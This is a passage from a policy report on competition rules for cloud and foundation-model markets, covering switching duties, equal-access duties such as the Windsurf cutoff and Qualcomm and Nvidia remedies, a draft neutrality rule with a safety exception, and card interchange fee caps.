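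The CMA also proposed in October to designate Microsoft in business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that the CMA would treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity", which would let it regulate how Microsoft licenses its software for use on competing clouds. Microsoft disputes the finding on business software. A spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* also welcomed what Microsoft took to be an acknowledgement that its position in cloud did not justify designation, but the CMA had said that it was keeping a full cloud investigation under review. By the February deadline, more than four years after Ofcom began its study, neither company's cloud business will have a UK switching duty that the CMA can enforce.

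### The EU's Data Act

The Data Act's switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover most cloud services, whatever the provider's size. The customer starts the process by giving no more than two months' notice. The provider must then support the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible, as Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act* explains. The customer can ask for longer, and has at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data.

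Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge for the switch, including for data transfer, but no more than the switch costs it. After that date, it may not charge for the switch. Providers may still charge egress fees at cost to customers who use two clouds in parallel, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025).

The law also addresses technical barriers, though less strictly. Providers of basic computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results on the new service. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces free of charge and, where no common standard exists, export data in a common machine-readable format. Contracts must list everything the customer can export, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that providers can exclude data that would reveal their trade secrets.

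The right to switch overrides minimum terms, even in older contracts. But a provider can still charge a penalty for early termination if it disclosed the penalty before the customer signed (DLA Piper, 2025). Suppose a company has promised to spend €1 million a year for three years and leaves after the first. If the penalty is a quarter of the remaining commitment, the company owes €500,000. The ban on switching charges would save it only €18,000 if it moved 200,000 gigabytes that would otherwise have cost nine cents each to transfer. The penalty has to be proportionate, but the courts have not yet settled what that means.

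The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen the switching rules for custom-made services and for smaller providers under older contracts, but keep the ban on switching charges.

The Digital Markets Act would add duties for AWS and Azure if the Commission designates them as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must give businesses that run their services on its platform free, continuous and real-time access to the data that they and their customers generate there. This helps a company keep an up-to-date copy elsewhere, whereas the Data Act's process starts only when the company gives notice. A gatekeeper also may not set disproportionate conditions for ending a contract or restrict users from switching between the applications they reach through its platform.

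The Digital Markets Act adds less on interoperability, because its most detailed technical duties concern operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging services and do not require two clouds to work together. In November 2025, the Commission opened a separate investigation into whether the law suits cloud services. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that the Data Act has a major gap on bundles of cloud and other products, which the Digital Markets Act could help to fill.

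### Whether customers switch more

There is no good evidence yet that these measures have led more customers to switch. The CMA's figure of less than 1% predates the UK commitments and the main Data Act rules. Its October 2026 announcement lists new connections, lower fees and migration tools but gives no new switching rate.

Between January and March 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft each stopped charging egress fees to departing customers worldwide. Few customers used the offers. AWS argued that this showed customers were satisfied, and Microsoft argued that egress fees were not a real barrier. The CMA considered the low uptake inconclusive. Customers had to apply and normally had only 60 days to finish leaving, and some probably did not know about the offers. The technical work of switching could also have deterred customers even without the fee.

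The data were also poor. Google did not track whether customers completed their moves, and Microsoft did not tell the CMA how many had applied. A regulator that imposes a switching duty should require the provider to count requests, refusals and completed moves from the first day.

The CMA also argued that cheaper switching can help customers who never switch, because their supplier has to take the threat of losing them more seriously. If so, these customers would get larger discounts when they renew their contracts, and a regulator could collect data on those discounts too.

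### Two networks on every debit card

American debit card rules ensure that a shop always has a second network available, so it can switch without moving anything. Since April 2012, banks have had to enable at least two unaffiliated networks on every debit card they issue. A card with a Visa logo might also work on STAR or NYCE, two smaller networks. The shop, or the company that processes its payments, chooses which network carries each transaction. The same law caps the fees that large banks receive, but the two-network rule applies to banks of every size.

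Its effects are clearest at small banks, because the cap does not apply to them. Federal Reserve figures show that in the years after 2011, the average fee small banks received fell on the networks that traditionally used PINs but stayed about the same on the main Visa and Mastercard networks. This suggests that the PIN networks competed for shops' business by lowering the fee, although other changes in the market may have contributed.

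The rule had a large gap in online shopping, where many cards' second network did not work, so merchants had no choice of network. The Federal Reserve amended the rule in 2022 to require two working networks for online payments from July 2023. In December 2022 the Federal Trade Commission also acted against Mastercard over digital wallets, which replace the card number with a substitute. The commission alleged that Mastercard had refused to convert these substitutes for competing networks, so online payments from the wallets had to use Mastercard's network. Mastercard agreed to an order requiring it to stop refusing.

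Visa still carried more than 60% of American debit payments in 2024, when the Justice Department sued it for monopolisation. The department alleged that Visa's contracts penalised merchants who sent too many payments to other networks. Visa denies breaking the law. Committed-spend discounts in cloud computing raise a similar concern. A customer that has an alternative for every transaction may still not use one if it would lose the discount on the rest of its business by moving a tenth of it.

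### What a deployer must redo

Switching to another model requires moving little data but doing a lot of checking. The table lists the main parts of this work. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks, and its memory is a set of stored notes about users and earlier work.

| Part | Work on a new model | What a rule could make portable |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite them, because the same wording can produce different answers | The text and its earlier versions |
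| Tests | Run them again and check the answers | Test cases, past answers and scores |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat the training | Training examples and settings |
| Tool connections | Adapt how the model requests data and actions | The connections, if both models support one standard |
| Agent memory | Import the notes and check how the new model uses them | The notes, in a documented format |

Tool connections are already becoming easier to move. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. The CMA noted that AWS and Microsoft had begun to support it. It also expected AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching between clouds. The same agents could rewrite much of the code around a model, and probably many of the prompts, but a bank would still have to make sure that the new system worked.

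A model's API seems to fit the Data Act's description of on-demand access to shared computing resources, but whether the Act covers it is not settled. If the Act applies, providers will have to export prompts, logs and agent memory free of charge from January 2027. The exclusion for trade secrets would probably let a provider keep the fine-tuned weights, which would be useless without the original model.

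A rule allowing deployers to reuse their logs might help them more. Several providers' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models, and a deployer may be unsure whether this bars it from fine-tuning another provider's model on its own past cases. A regulator could state that a deployer may use its logs to test and adapt a replacement for the same task. Providers would reasonably want the permission limited to that use, since a competitor could otherwise pose as a deployer and copy the model's abilities.

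### What a switch might cost

Suppose a bank uses one model for 12 tasks and pays $360,000 a year for it. Eight of the tasks produce written answers that staff must read during testing, 2,200 for each task. The other four can be scored automatically at negligible cost. All the figures are illustrative.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Moving 2,000 gigabytes of files and logs, at $0.09 each | $180 |
| Rewriting prompts for 12 tasks, 5 days each at $800 a day | $48,000 |
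| Repeating the fine-tuning for two tasks | $40,000 |
| Reconnecting tools, 10 days at $800 | $8,000 |
| Reading 17,600 test answers, 3 minutes each at $100 an hour | $88,000 |
| Independent review and approval, 10 days for each task at $800 | $96,000 |
| Running both models for two months | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$340,180** |

Data transfer makes up about 0.05% of the switching cost, so a ban on egress fees would not change the bank's decision. Testing, approval and running the two models in parallel make up 72%. If the new provider charged 20% less, the bank would save $72,000 a year and take 4.7 years to recover the switching cost, by which time both models would be long obsolete.

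The bank can reduce this cost by keeping a permanent set of test cases with agreed answers. Reading might then cost $15,000 instead of $88,000, and the reviewers might need half as long. The total would fall to about $219,000 and the payback time to three years. A financial regulator could also help by saying what evidence it expects when a bank replaces one model with another, since uncertainty about this probably makes reviews longer.

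A version of the debit card rule would make the bank do most of the work of switching in advance. For each critical task, it would have to keep a tested and approved second model from an unaffiliated provider. It could then switch within hours during an outage and bargain harder over price. But two models can give different answers, whereas any two card networks will deliver the same $40 to a shop, so the bank would have to repeat some tests whenever either model changed. That expense is hard to justify for a tool that drafts internal emails. If the model comes inside a product such as fraud-detection software, the software company, like the bank that issues a debit card, would have to make its product work with two models and let the customer choose between them.

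### When the provider retires a version

A deployer has to repeat much of this work whenever its own provider retires a version. In the example, if the bank moved to its current provider's next version, it might spend half as much on prompts as it would to switch providers, and nothing on data transfer or tools, but it would still spend $308,000. Switching to the competitor then would cost only about $32,000 more, which the competitor's lower price would recover in under six months. Forced retirements are therefore expensive for deployers, but they also give competitors their best opportunity to win customers.

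A minimum notice period gives the deployer time to use that opportunity. Twelve months would cover even a nine-month approval process, and would cost the provider little if it already planned to run the old version for most of that time. However, notice does not reduce the amount of retesting.

A duty to keep old versions available would let the deployer postpone retesting, or skip every other version and retest half as often. If an old version needs at least 16 chips running continuously at $3 an hour each, keeping it available costs the provider 16 × $3 × 8,760 hours = $420,480 a year, even if hardly anyone uses it. Twenty banks like the one in the example would together spend over $6 million on retesting, so a year's delay could be well worth paying for. A larger model might need many times more chips, and the provider would bear the cost for each old version in each region.

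Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model in service. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but not to keep offering the models to customers. A rule could require a year's notice before a provider withdraws a version in critical use, and give deployers the right to buy an extension together at a price that covers the chips. It should still let the provider withdraw a version early if it finds a serious safety flaw, but require it to show the regulator the evidence.

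## Duties to serve customers on equal terms

Access duties require a supplier to serve customers, including competitors, on equal terms. A deployer that competes with its supplier may need this protection because the supplier may not want it as a customer. Switching duties don't address this problem, since they help a deployer leave its supplier.

### When refusing a competitor pays

Suppose a model provider earns a profit of $8 a month on each user of an independent coding tool that runs on its model, and $12 on each user of its own coding tool. If it cuts off the independent tool, it loses $8 a month for every user of that tool and gains $12 for each one who switches to its own. Cutting off the tool therefore raises the provider's profit if more than two thirds (8/12) of the users switch.

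Competition between models makes a provider less likely to refuse to serve a tool that uses its model. If the tool can send its requests to another model the same day, it will keep most of its users and the provider will lose a customer. But the provider may accept a short-term loss to stop a competitor from growing, or to keep its model away from a larger rival.

A dominant provider can also harm competitors without refusing to serve them, by withholding new versions or using a price squeeze. Suppose it charges independent companies $15 a month per user for the model and sells its own tool for $18. An independent company that spends another $5 per user on everything else must charge $20 to break even. Requiring the provider to bill itself $15 for its own tool would change nothing, because the money would stay within the company. A regulator would have to ask whether the tool could cover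 its costs if its maker had to buy the model from another company at $15.

American antitrust law does little to secure equal terms for customers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for broadband lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale at all.

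Governments have three main remedies when a foundation model supplier also competes with its customers. A non-discrimination rule lets the supplier stay in both businesses and regulates how it treats customers. Separation bars it from one of the businesses, which removes its incentive to disadvantage customers. Merger control can stop a supplier from buying a company that competes with its customers, or attach conditions to the purchase, but does nothing when the supplier builds the competing product itself.

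*An Antimonopoly Approach* argues that separation is the easiest remedy to police, since a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in. Enforcing equal treatment requires audits, or complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. But a separated supplier can still favour one outside customer over another, so separation may need a non-discrimination rule as well. Separation would also be drastic in the model market. OpenAI would have to give up either ChatGPT or the models behind it, and lose whatever it gains from developing the two together.

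### Qualcomm in Korea and the United States

Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that every maker of such chips needs. It had promised the organisations that set mobile standards that it would license these patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. According to the Korea Fair Trade Commission's *Strict Sanctions on Qualcomm's Abuse of Cellular SEPs* (2016), Qualcomm refused licences to Samsung, Intel and Via. It gave other chipmakers only restricted licences, which limited whom they could sell to, and asked them to report their sales and their customers' names. Qualcomm had concluded that fully licensing competitors would make it hard to keep collecting royalties from phone makers.

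In December 2016 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Qualcomm 1.03 trillion won and ordered it to negotiate in good faith with any chipmaker that asked for a licence. Qualcomm had to send a draft that included its method for calculating royalties. If the talks failed, both sides had to accept the decision of an independent third party. Qualcomm also had to report new and amended agreements so that the commission could check compliance, and tell chipmakers and phone makers about the order so that they knew what they could ask for. The order covered only dealings that affected Korea.

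Qualcomm (2017) stressed that the order did not limit royalties consistent with its FRAND promise. The Seoul High Court refused to suspend the order during the appeal, finding that it would not cause the company irreparable harm. In April 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the fine and the findings on refused licences, according to KED Global's *S.Korean supreme court upholds $800 mn fine against Qualcomm* (2023). KED Global reports that six of the ten corrective orders survived, while TelecomLead's *Fine of $761 mn on Qualcomm for unfair business practices upheld* puts the number at eight.

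The litigation settled whether the order was lawful, but not whether it brought competitors into the market. The commission had noted that nine of the 11 major modem chipmakers of 2008 had left the market by late 2015. Yet its figures also show Qualcomm's share of revenue from 4G chips falling from 96% in 2013 to 69% in 2015, before the order was issued. The number of full licences that chipmakers obtained after the order would be a better measure of its success than changes in market share.

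In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) won a similar case against Qualcomm in May 2019, along with a worldwide injunction, but an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2020. The court held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license competing chip suppliers (Mayer Brown, 2020). It also held that the FTC had not shown that any breach of the FRAND promise harmed those suppliers' opportunities. The Justice Department had sided with Qualcomm against the FTC.

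The American court and the Korean commission disagreed about what a competitor loses without a licence. According to Haug Partners' *Ninth Circuit Reverses Northern District of California Decision in FTC v. Qualcomm*, the court thought that competitors could use the patents anyway and that Qualcomm charged phone makers the same royalty whichever company's chip they bought. The Korean commission said, in effect, that an unlicensed chip was a riskier product because its maker could safely sell it only to phone companies that already had an agreement with Qualcomm, which gave Qualcomm leverage over its competitors' customers.

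### Nvidia's two acquisitions

Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the equipment that links servers together, for $6.9 billion in 2020. China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, approved the purchase with conditions. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) attributes the regulator's concern to the companies' shares of the Chinese market, where Nvidia had 95–100% of sales of AI accelerator chips and Mellanox had 80–85% of sales of one type of networking equipment.

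Nvidia had to keep supplying both products to Chinese customers on FRAND terms, let them work with competitors' equipment, and give customers the chance to stockpile a year's supply. It could not force customers to buy the two together, nor give worse service, prices or software functions to those who bought them separately, the latter according to 倪 in the Global Times article *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*. Competitors had to receive information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of Nvidia getting them, according to Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations*. The two businesses had to keep separate teams that did not exchange confidential information. Nvidia had to wait six years before asking for any condition to be lifted.

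Chinese regulators normally rely on monitoring trustees, often law or accounting firms, to check compliance with FRAND conditions. Bai, Man and Yan (2022), in *An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China*, consider such firms better at supervising the sale of a business than at judging whether two semiconductor contracts are equivalent. They add that no comprehensive report shows whether FRAND conditions in China have worked, although seven of the ten conditional approvals published from 2020 until their article appeared included them.

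On 15 September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, and said it would investigate further before deciding on penalties (JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025)). It did not explain what Nvidia had done wrong. The announcement came during trade talks between China and the United States (Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025)). American export controls had stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China, so it could not have met an unlimited duty to supply. The finding is therefore poor evidence of how well the conditions protected customers.

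The regulator also kept two of the conditions secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia won the approval by agreeing not to move critical technology to the United States. Secret conditions are weak as access duties because customers cannot report a breach of terms they have never seen.

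Later in 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, including Nvidia's competitors. At the time it made no chips of its own, so it had little reason to prefer one licensee to another. Nvidia offered to continue licensing the designs to everyone and to keep licensees' secrets from its own engineers. The UK's CMA concluded in 2021 that such promises would not be enough, and the FTC sued to block the purchase that December. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, so the promises never took effect.

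Arm went public in 2023 and kept licensing its designs. In July 2025 its chief executive said the company was investing so that it might make its own chips, which would mean competing with its customers. Stopping the merger prevented Nvidia from controlling Arm, but it could not ensure that Arm would remain neutral.

### Opening payment systems to non-banks

Money-transfer companies such as Wise compete with banks, but for years they needed a bank to connect them to the systems that move money between accounts. The bank could raise its fees, offer a slower connection or close the account. In July 2017 the Bank of England let non-bank payment companies apply for their own accounts at the central bank, which they need to settle payments directly. Wise, then called TransferWise, was the first to join the UK's instant payment system this way, in April 2018.

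The EU widened access to payment systems later. A 1998 law had in effect reserved direct membership of the major ones for banks and a few similar institutions. A 2024 law on instant payments opened membership to non-bank payment companies, and the euro area's central banks began admitting them to their own system in October 2025. Applicants must show how they protect customers' money and how they would close down in an orderly way.

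After the change, the companies that joined no longer depended on a sponsoring bank. The UK's instant payment system grew from roughly ten direct members in the mid-2010s to more than 30 within several years, though new banks account for part of the increase. Many smaller companies still use a sponsor because direct membership requires their own technical connection and staff to run it at all hours. UK and EU rules give them some protection by requiring a bank that refuses a payment company an account to send its reasons to the regulator.

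A merger in this industry also led to access conditions. Worldline, a French payments company, had a near-monopoly on software that card payment processors needed, and was about to gain control of one of them, PaySquare. According to Bai and colleagues, the European Commission accepted a commitment to license the software to PaySquare's competitors on terms no worse than PaySquare's own.

Admission to a payment system is a good template for access to AI, because applicants must meet published criteria and the operator vets them before they start. But a new member adds little load to a payment system, while a large new customer of a model provider may need thousands of chips that someone else is already using.

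### Anthropic and Windsurf

In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a startup that sold an AI coding tool, for $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to several Claude models within five days. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes these events in detail.

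Anthropic gave two reasons for the decision. A spokesperson said it was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and two days after the notice a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The decision also helped Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf, though the company's statements do not show that this competition influenced the decision.

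Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. The sale to OpenAI fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest. Windsurf now offers more than 20 models, and its default is based on Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic also stopped its competitor xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool and an Anthropic customer.

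An American court might see a case by Windsurf against Anthropic as stronger than the one against Qualcomm. The law sometimes requires a dominant company to deal with a competitor if the company has ended a profitable relationship with it or refuses to sell it a product that it sells to others. Crowell & Moring's *No License, No Chips, No Problem* explains that Qualcomm had done neither. Anthropic cut off an existing customer while selling the same models to other companies. But Windsurf would still have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, and Windsurf could offer its users OpenAI's and Google's models instead. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a venture capital firm's estimate that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs later that year.

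Much of the immediate damage came from the five-day deadline. With 90 days' notice, Windsurf could have tested other models and warned its users, and OpenAI's planned purchase of the company collapsed within that time. A notice period would be far easier to enforce than a duty of equal treatment, and would not require proof that the provider was dominant.

### Who gets a dangerous model first

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview but limited its release because it feared the model could expose unknown security weaknesses. Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) reports that the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with the leaders of systemically important banks.

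Keeping such a model from the general public is reasonable because defenders need time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. An equal-access rule that made Anthropic sell it to everyone on the first day would have been reckless.

Releasing a model to selected users first gives them a commercial advantage. If one security company has the model and a competitor with equally good safeguards does not, the first can find flaws in customers' systems that the second will miss. A bank without access may stay vulnerable for longer than banks that have it. The provider can also use the model to improve its own products while companies without access wait. These effects can occur without any bad intent, and they grow the longer access is restricted.

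### Proposals for neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers of a foundation model. Their draft covers prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions, and it counts the provider's own products as customers. Providers could still sell faster service at a higher price if the tiers did not themselves discriminate unreasonably. The draft also contains specific prohibitions. A provider could not:

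- bundle access to the model with an unrelated product;
- favour its own products, or companies it has invested in, when computing capacity is short;
- charge customers for switching models or using several;
- use confidential information from a customer's product to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and how they set priorities. The concern behind the ban on favouritism comes partly from an FTC investigation, which found that a large cloud company had given its partner, a major model developer, priority over a startup for scarce chips.

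Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. They are probably right, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different situation from other customers. A clearer rule would bar suppliers from treating a customer differently solely because of who owns it.

The draft has two larger problems, both of which would defeat the purpose of designation. It has no size threshold, so a startup with ten customers would have the same duties as OpenAI. Its definition of a foundation model is so broad that it could include a simple statistical program.

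The second problem is that the safety exception doesn't explicitly let providers refuse dangerous customers, though Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean it to. It says that nothing in the draft requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", which only frees providers from a duty to protect. A court could still find that refusing a suspected criminal is reasonable under the general rule, but a provider that must decide quickly whether to block a suspected attack needs more certainty.

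In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) repeat the case for neutrality and note that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has signalled that it will probably buy Cursor. If it does, Cursor will have a reason to favour xAI's models, and xAI will have a reason to favour Cursor. They also report that the European Commission has decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI, although the law already bans similar favouritism on other platforms.

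*An Antimonopoly Approach*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, sets out a wider programme for the whole supply chain. They would separate cloud computing from the businesses that run on it, so that Amazon, for example, could not favour its own models on its cloud. Chipmakers, clouds and model providers could all have non-discrimination duties, and a common API would make it easier to move between models. They also suggest a publicly owned cloud, and cooperatives in which universities and other users own the computing they rely on.

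The advantage of public or cooperative computing over a rule is that a deployer refused by a provider could go elsewhere without first winning a dispute. A public cloud could run open-weight models, though these might not be enough for a coding company whose competitors had the newest closed model. Separating cloud providers from model developers would not have helped Windsurf either, since the conflict of interest was between Anthropic's model business and its own coding tool.

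### Scarce capacity and uneven quality

Providers often cannot serve everyone who is willing to pay. Suppose a provider can handle 100 million requests an hour, but its own products need 60 million and outside customers need 80 million. If it serves its own products first, outside customers get 40 million, half of what they need. If it cuts both groups by the same proportion, each gets about 71% of what it needs, or 43 million for the provider's products and 57 million for outside customers.

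Customers would exaggerate their needs under a proportional system, so the provider should base each share on recent use. That would hurt new companies with no record, so the provider could reserve a few per cent of capacity for them. Urgent requests from a hospital might also deserve priority over requests from a tool that makes birthday cards. The provider can publish priorities that allow for this, as long as it applies them to its own products too.

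Equal quality is harder to define because two customers may use the same model very differently. If one sends short questions and the other sends whole legal files, their waiting times will differ even when the provider treats them identically. According to Bai and colleagues, Chinese merger conditions generally compare a customer's terms with past terms and with other customers' terms. EU conditions often compare them with the terms the supplier gives its own business.

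The best benchmark for equal terms is how a provider treats its own product, but only for the few things an auditor can measure, such as when a new version becomes available, the price, the usage limits and the waiting time for identical requests. Past terms are a poor benchmark when a provider replaces its models every few months, and comparing outside customers with each other won't reveal a provider that treats them all equally badly.

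An auditor could send the same requests through the provider's own product and through an ordinary customer account, at the same times of day. It would need about 2,300 requests through each route to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a difference between a 1% failure rate on one route and 2% on the other. The test would be cheap enough to repeat every week. The auditor would need access to the connection between the provider's product and the model, since the product may add its own instructions to each request.

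### A rule with a safety exception

A rule for designated providers could read as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

1. You must offer deployers the model versions that your own commercial products use, from the same day, with the same prices, speed and usage limits for comparable use.
2. You may not refuse or restrict a customer because it competes with you or because a competitor owns it.
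3. If you run short of capacity, you must share the cuts by a published formula that includes your own products.
4. You may refuse, restrict or delay access if you have specific evidence of a serious risk of harm. You must restrict no more than the risk requires and apply the same standard to your own products and partners.
5. You may release a dangerous model to selected users first. You must publish the selection criteria, admit applicants who meet them as capacity allows, and review the restriction every 60 days. Until then, you may not use the model in commercial products that compete with those of excluded applicants.
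6. If you use the safety exception against a customer, you must send your evidence to the regulator within two working days and give the customer as much of the reason as is safe.
7. An independent reviewer must decide disputes within ten working days. You must keep supplying an existing customer until then, unless you are relying on the safety exception.

Requiring supply to continue during a dispute has a precedent. Bai and colleagues report that in a European television merger, the supplier had to honour existing agreements until an arbitrator had decided. The duty to send reasons to the regulator follows the rule for banks that refuse accounts to payment companies. Ten days is quick for a legal dispute, but Windsurf had only five days' warning.

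The fifth provision involves the hardest compromise. It still lets the provider use a restricted model for internal research, which could indirectly improve its other products, but a ban on internal use would also stop the provider from studying the model's dangers. The regulator could limit the provider's advantage by ending the restriction as soon as the safety reasons for it no longer apply.

### How a provider could misuse the exception

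A provider that wants to exclude a competitor will rarely put that reason in writing. It can cite safety instead, because almost any capable AI tool has some dangerous use. A coding tool, for example, can help with cyberattacks. The regulator therefore has to compare how the provider treats different companies whose tools pose similar risks.

| Possible misuse | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
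| Refusing a competitor on thin evidence | Refusals of non-competitors with similar evidence, with the names removed |
| Keeping a competitor in a long safety review | Days in review for competitors, partners and other customers |
| Choosing commercial partners for early access | Accepted and rejected applications against the published criteria |
| Setting filters that break competing products | The same harmless requests sent through both products |
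| Demanding product secrets as part of the safety check | Records of which employees opened the information |

Regulators can compare refusal rates to decide which refusals to examine. Suppose a provider refuses 1% of ordinary applicants on safety grounds but three of 30 competitors. If competitors had the same 1% risk of refusal, three or more refusals would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. This would justify reading the files on those three refusals, but it would not prove abuse, because competitors may be more likely to build security tools or other risky products.

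The reviewers need enough technical knowledge to judge the evidence, and they must keep it secret, since a file on a blocked attack may explain how to carry out the attack. They should not work for another model provider or depend on one for most of their income. They should also examine some approvals, because a review of refusals alone would not reveal that a provider had refused a competitor's security tool while allowing its own to do the same thing.

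A provider should never need an auditor's permission to block a suspected attack. If the auditor later finds that the provider acted in good faith on weak evidence, restoring the customer's access may be enough. If the provider invented the danger, or ignored the same danger in its own product, it should compensate the customer for lost business and pay a penalty larger than its gain.

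## Limits on prices

A provider that must offer every customer equal terms can still overcharge them all by the same amount. Only a limit on the price itself would prevent this, and the best evidence on how such limits work comes from card payments. The caps on card fees took effect on known dates, and the American cap covers only large banks, so researchers can compare fees before and after it, and between banks it covers and banks it doesn't.

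### Why competition can raise card fees

A card payment has four parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the merchant, and the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer. On each payment the acquirer pays the issuing bank an interchange fee, which it recovers from the merchant. The card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, sets the interchange fee but earns its income from separate scheme and processing fees.

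Suppose one card network gives issuing banks 1.5% of each purchase and a second offers 1.8%. Banks will prefer to issue the second network's cards, and can spend some of the extra money on rewards that attract cardholders. Few merchants can afford to turn those cardholders away, so the second network loses little by being more expensive, and competition forces the first to raise its fee to match.

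Wang explains in *Regulating Competing Payment Networks* that a person who uses a rewards card gets the whole reward but pays only part of the resulting rise in shop prices, because merchants usually charge everyone the same. Each person therefore does better by using the card, even though they might all prefer lower prices and no rewards.

A high fee for merchants is not necessarily a sign of abuse, however. A card is useful to shoppers only if merchants accept it, and to merchants only if shoppers carry it. In economic theory, it may therefore be best to charge one side more than cost and the other side less. Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2019), in *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets*, stress that the fees networks choose may still be wrong for society, and that a regulator cannot work out how wrong from theory alone.

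### The merchant-indifference test

One way to set a cap is to base it on what a card payment is worth to the merchant. Under the merchant-indifference test, associated with the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, the right fee is one at which a merchant does not mind whether a customer already at the till pays by card or in cash. Suppose that a €50 cash payment costs a shop 30 cents in counting, transport and theft, and that a card payment costs it 20 cents before interchange. The shop is indifferent at an interchange fee of 10 cents, or 0.2%. If the fee is higher, the shop would prefer cash and takes the card only because it might otherwise lose the sale.

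The EU relied on this test when it capped interchange fees on consumer cards at 0.2% for debit and 0.3% for credit in *Regulation (EU) 2015/751*.

The result depends heavily on the cost of cash. As fewer people use cash, the cost of safes and security vans is spread over fewer payments, so each cash payment costs more. The test then allows a higher card fee, even if cards cost no more to process.

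The test would be almost useless for a foundation model. If a lawyer charges $100 to summarise a file and a model can do it for 20 cents, a deployer would be indifferent between the two at a model price near $100. Comparing the model with a competitor's model would give a more sensible figure, but that figure is the market price, which may be what the regulator is worried about.

### The American and Australian caps

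In the Durbin Amendment, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, Congress required debit interchange fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the issuing bank's costs. The Federal Reserve's rule, in force since October 2011, allows banks with at least $10 billion in assets to receive up to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, and one more cent if they meet fraud-prevention standards. The rule exempts smaller banks and does not cap credit card interchange fees.

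| Purchase | Base | 0.05% of purchase | Fraud prevention | Maximum fee | Share of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 21 cents | 2.5 cents | 1 cent | 24.5 cents | 0.49% |
| $5 | 21 cents | 0.25 cents | 1 cent | About 22.3 cents | 4.45% |

Before the cap, networks offered lower fees on small purchases. A tariff of 1.5% plus 4 cents, for example, would come to 11.5 cents on a $5 purchase. Under the new rule, the networks moved to a single fee at the maximum, so a coffee shop could pay nearly twice as much on the same purchase. The rule did not require this, but the cap had cut fees on large purchases, which gave the networks less reason to keep issuing banks' fees low on small ones.

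Australia capped credit card fees before either the United States or the EU. Until recently, no credit card fee could exceed 0.8% and each network's average had to stay around 0.5%, while the ceiling for most debit cards was 10 cents or 0.2%. The limit on averages let a network set higher fees on some cards if it had enough cards with low fees. In March 2026, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of Merchant Card Payment Costs and Surcharging* (2026) abolished that limit and cut the ceiling for domestic consumer credit cards to 0.3%.

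Australia also gave up on surcharges, the extra amounts merchants charge customers who pay by card. They were meant to steer customers towards cheaper ways to pay. In its *Review of Retail Payments Regulation* (2026), the Reserve Bank concluded that customers now find surcharges hard to avoid and surcharging should end from 1 October 2026.

### Who gained from the American cap

The cap reduced large banks' fee on the average debit purchase of $38 from 43 cents to 24. To trace where the money went, Mukharlyamov and Sarin compared 46 banking groups above the $10 billion threshold with 405 below it. The large banks lost over 30% of their interchange revenue, or $5.5 billion a year, while the exempt banks had no comparable fall.

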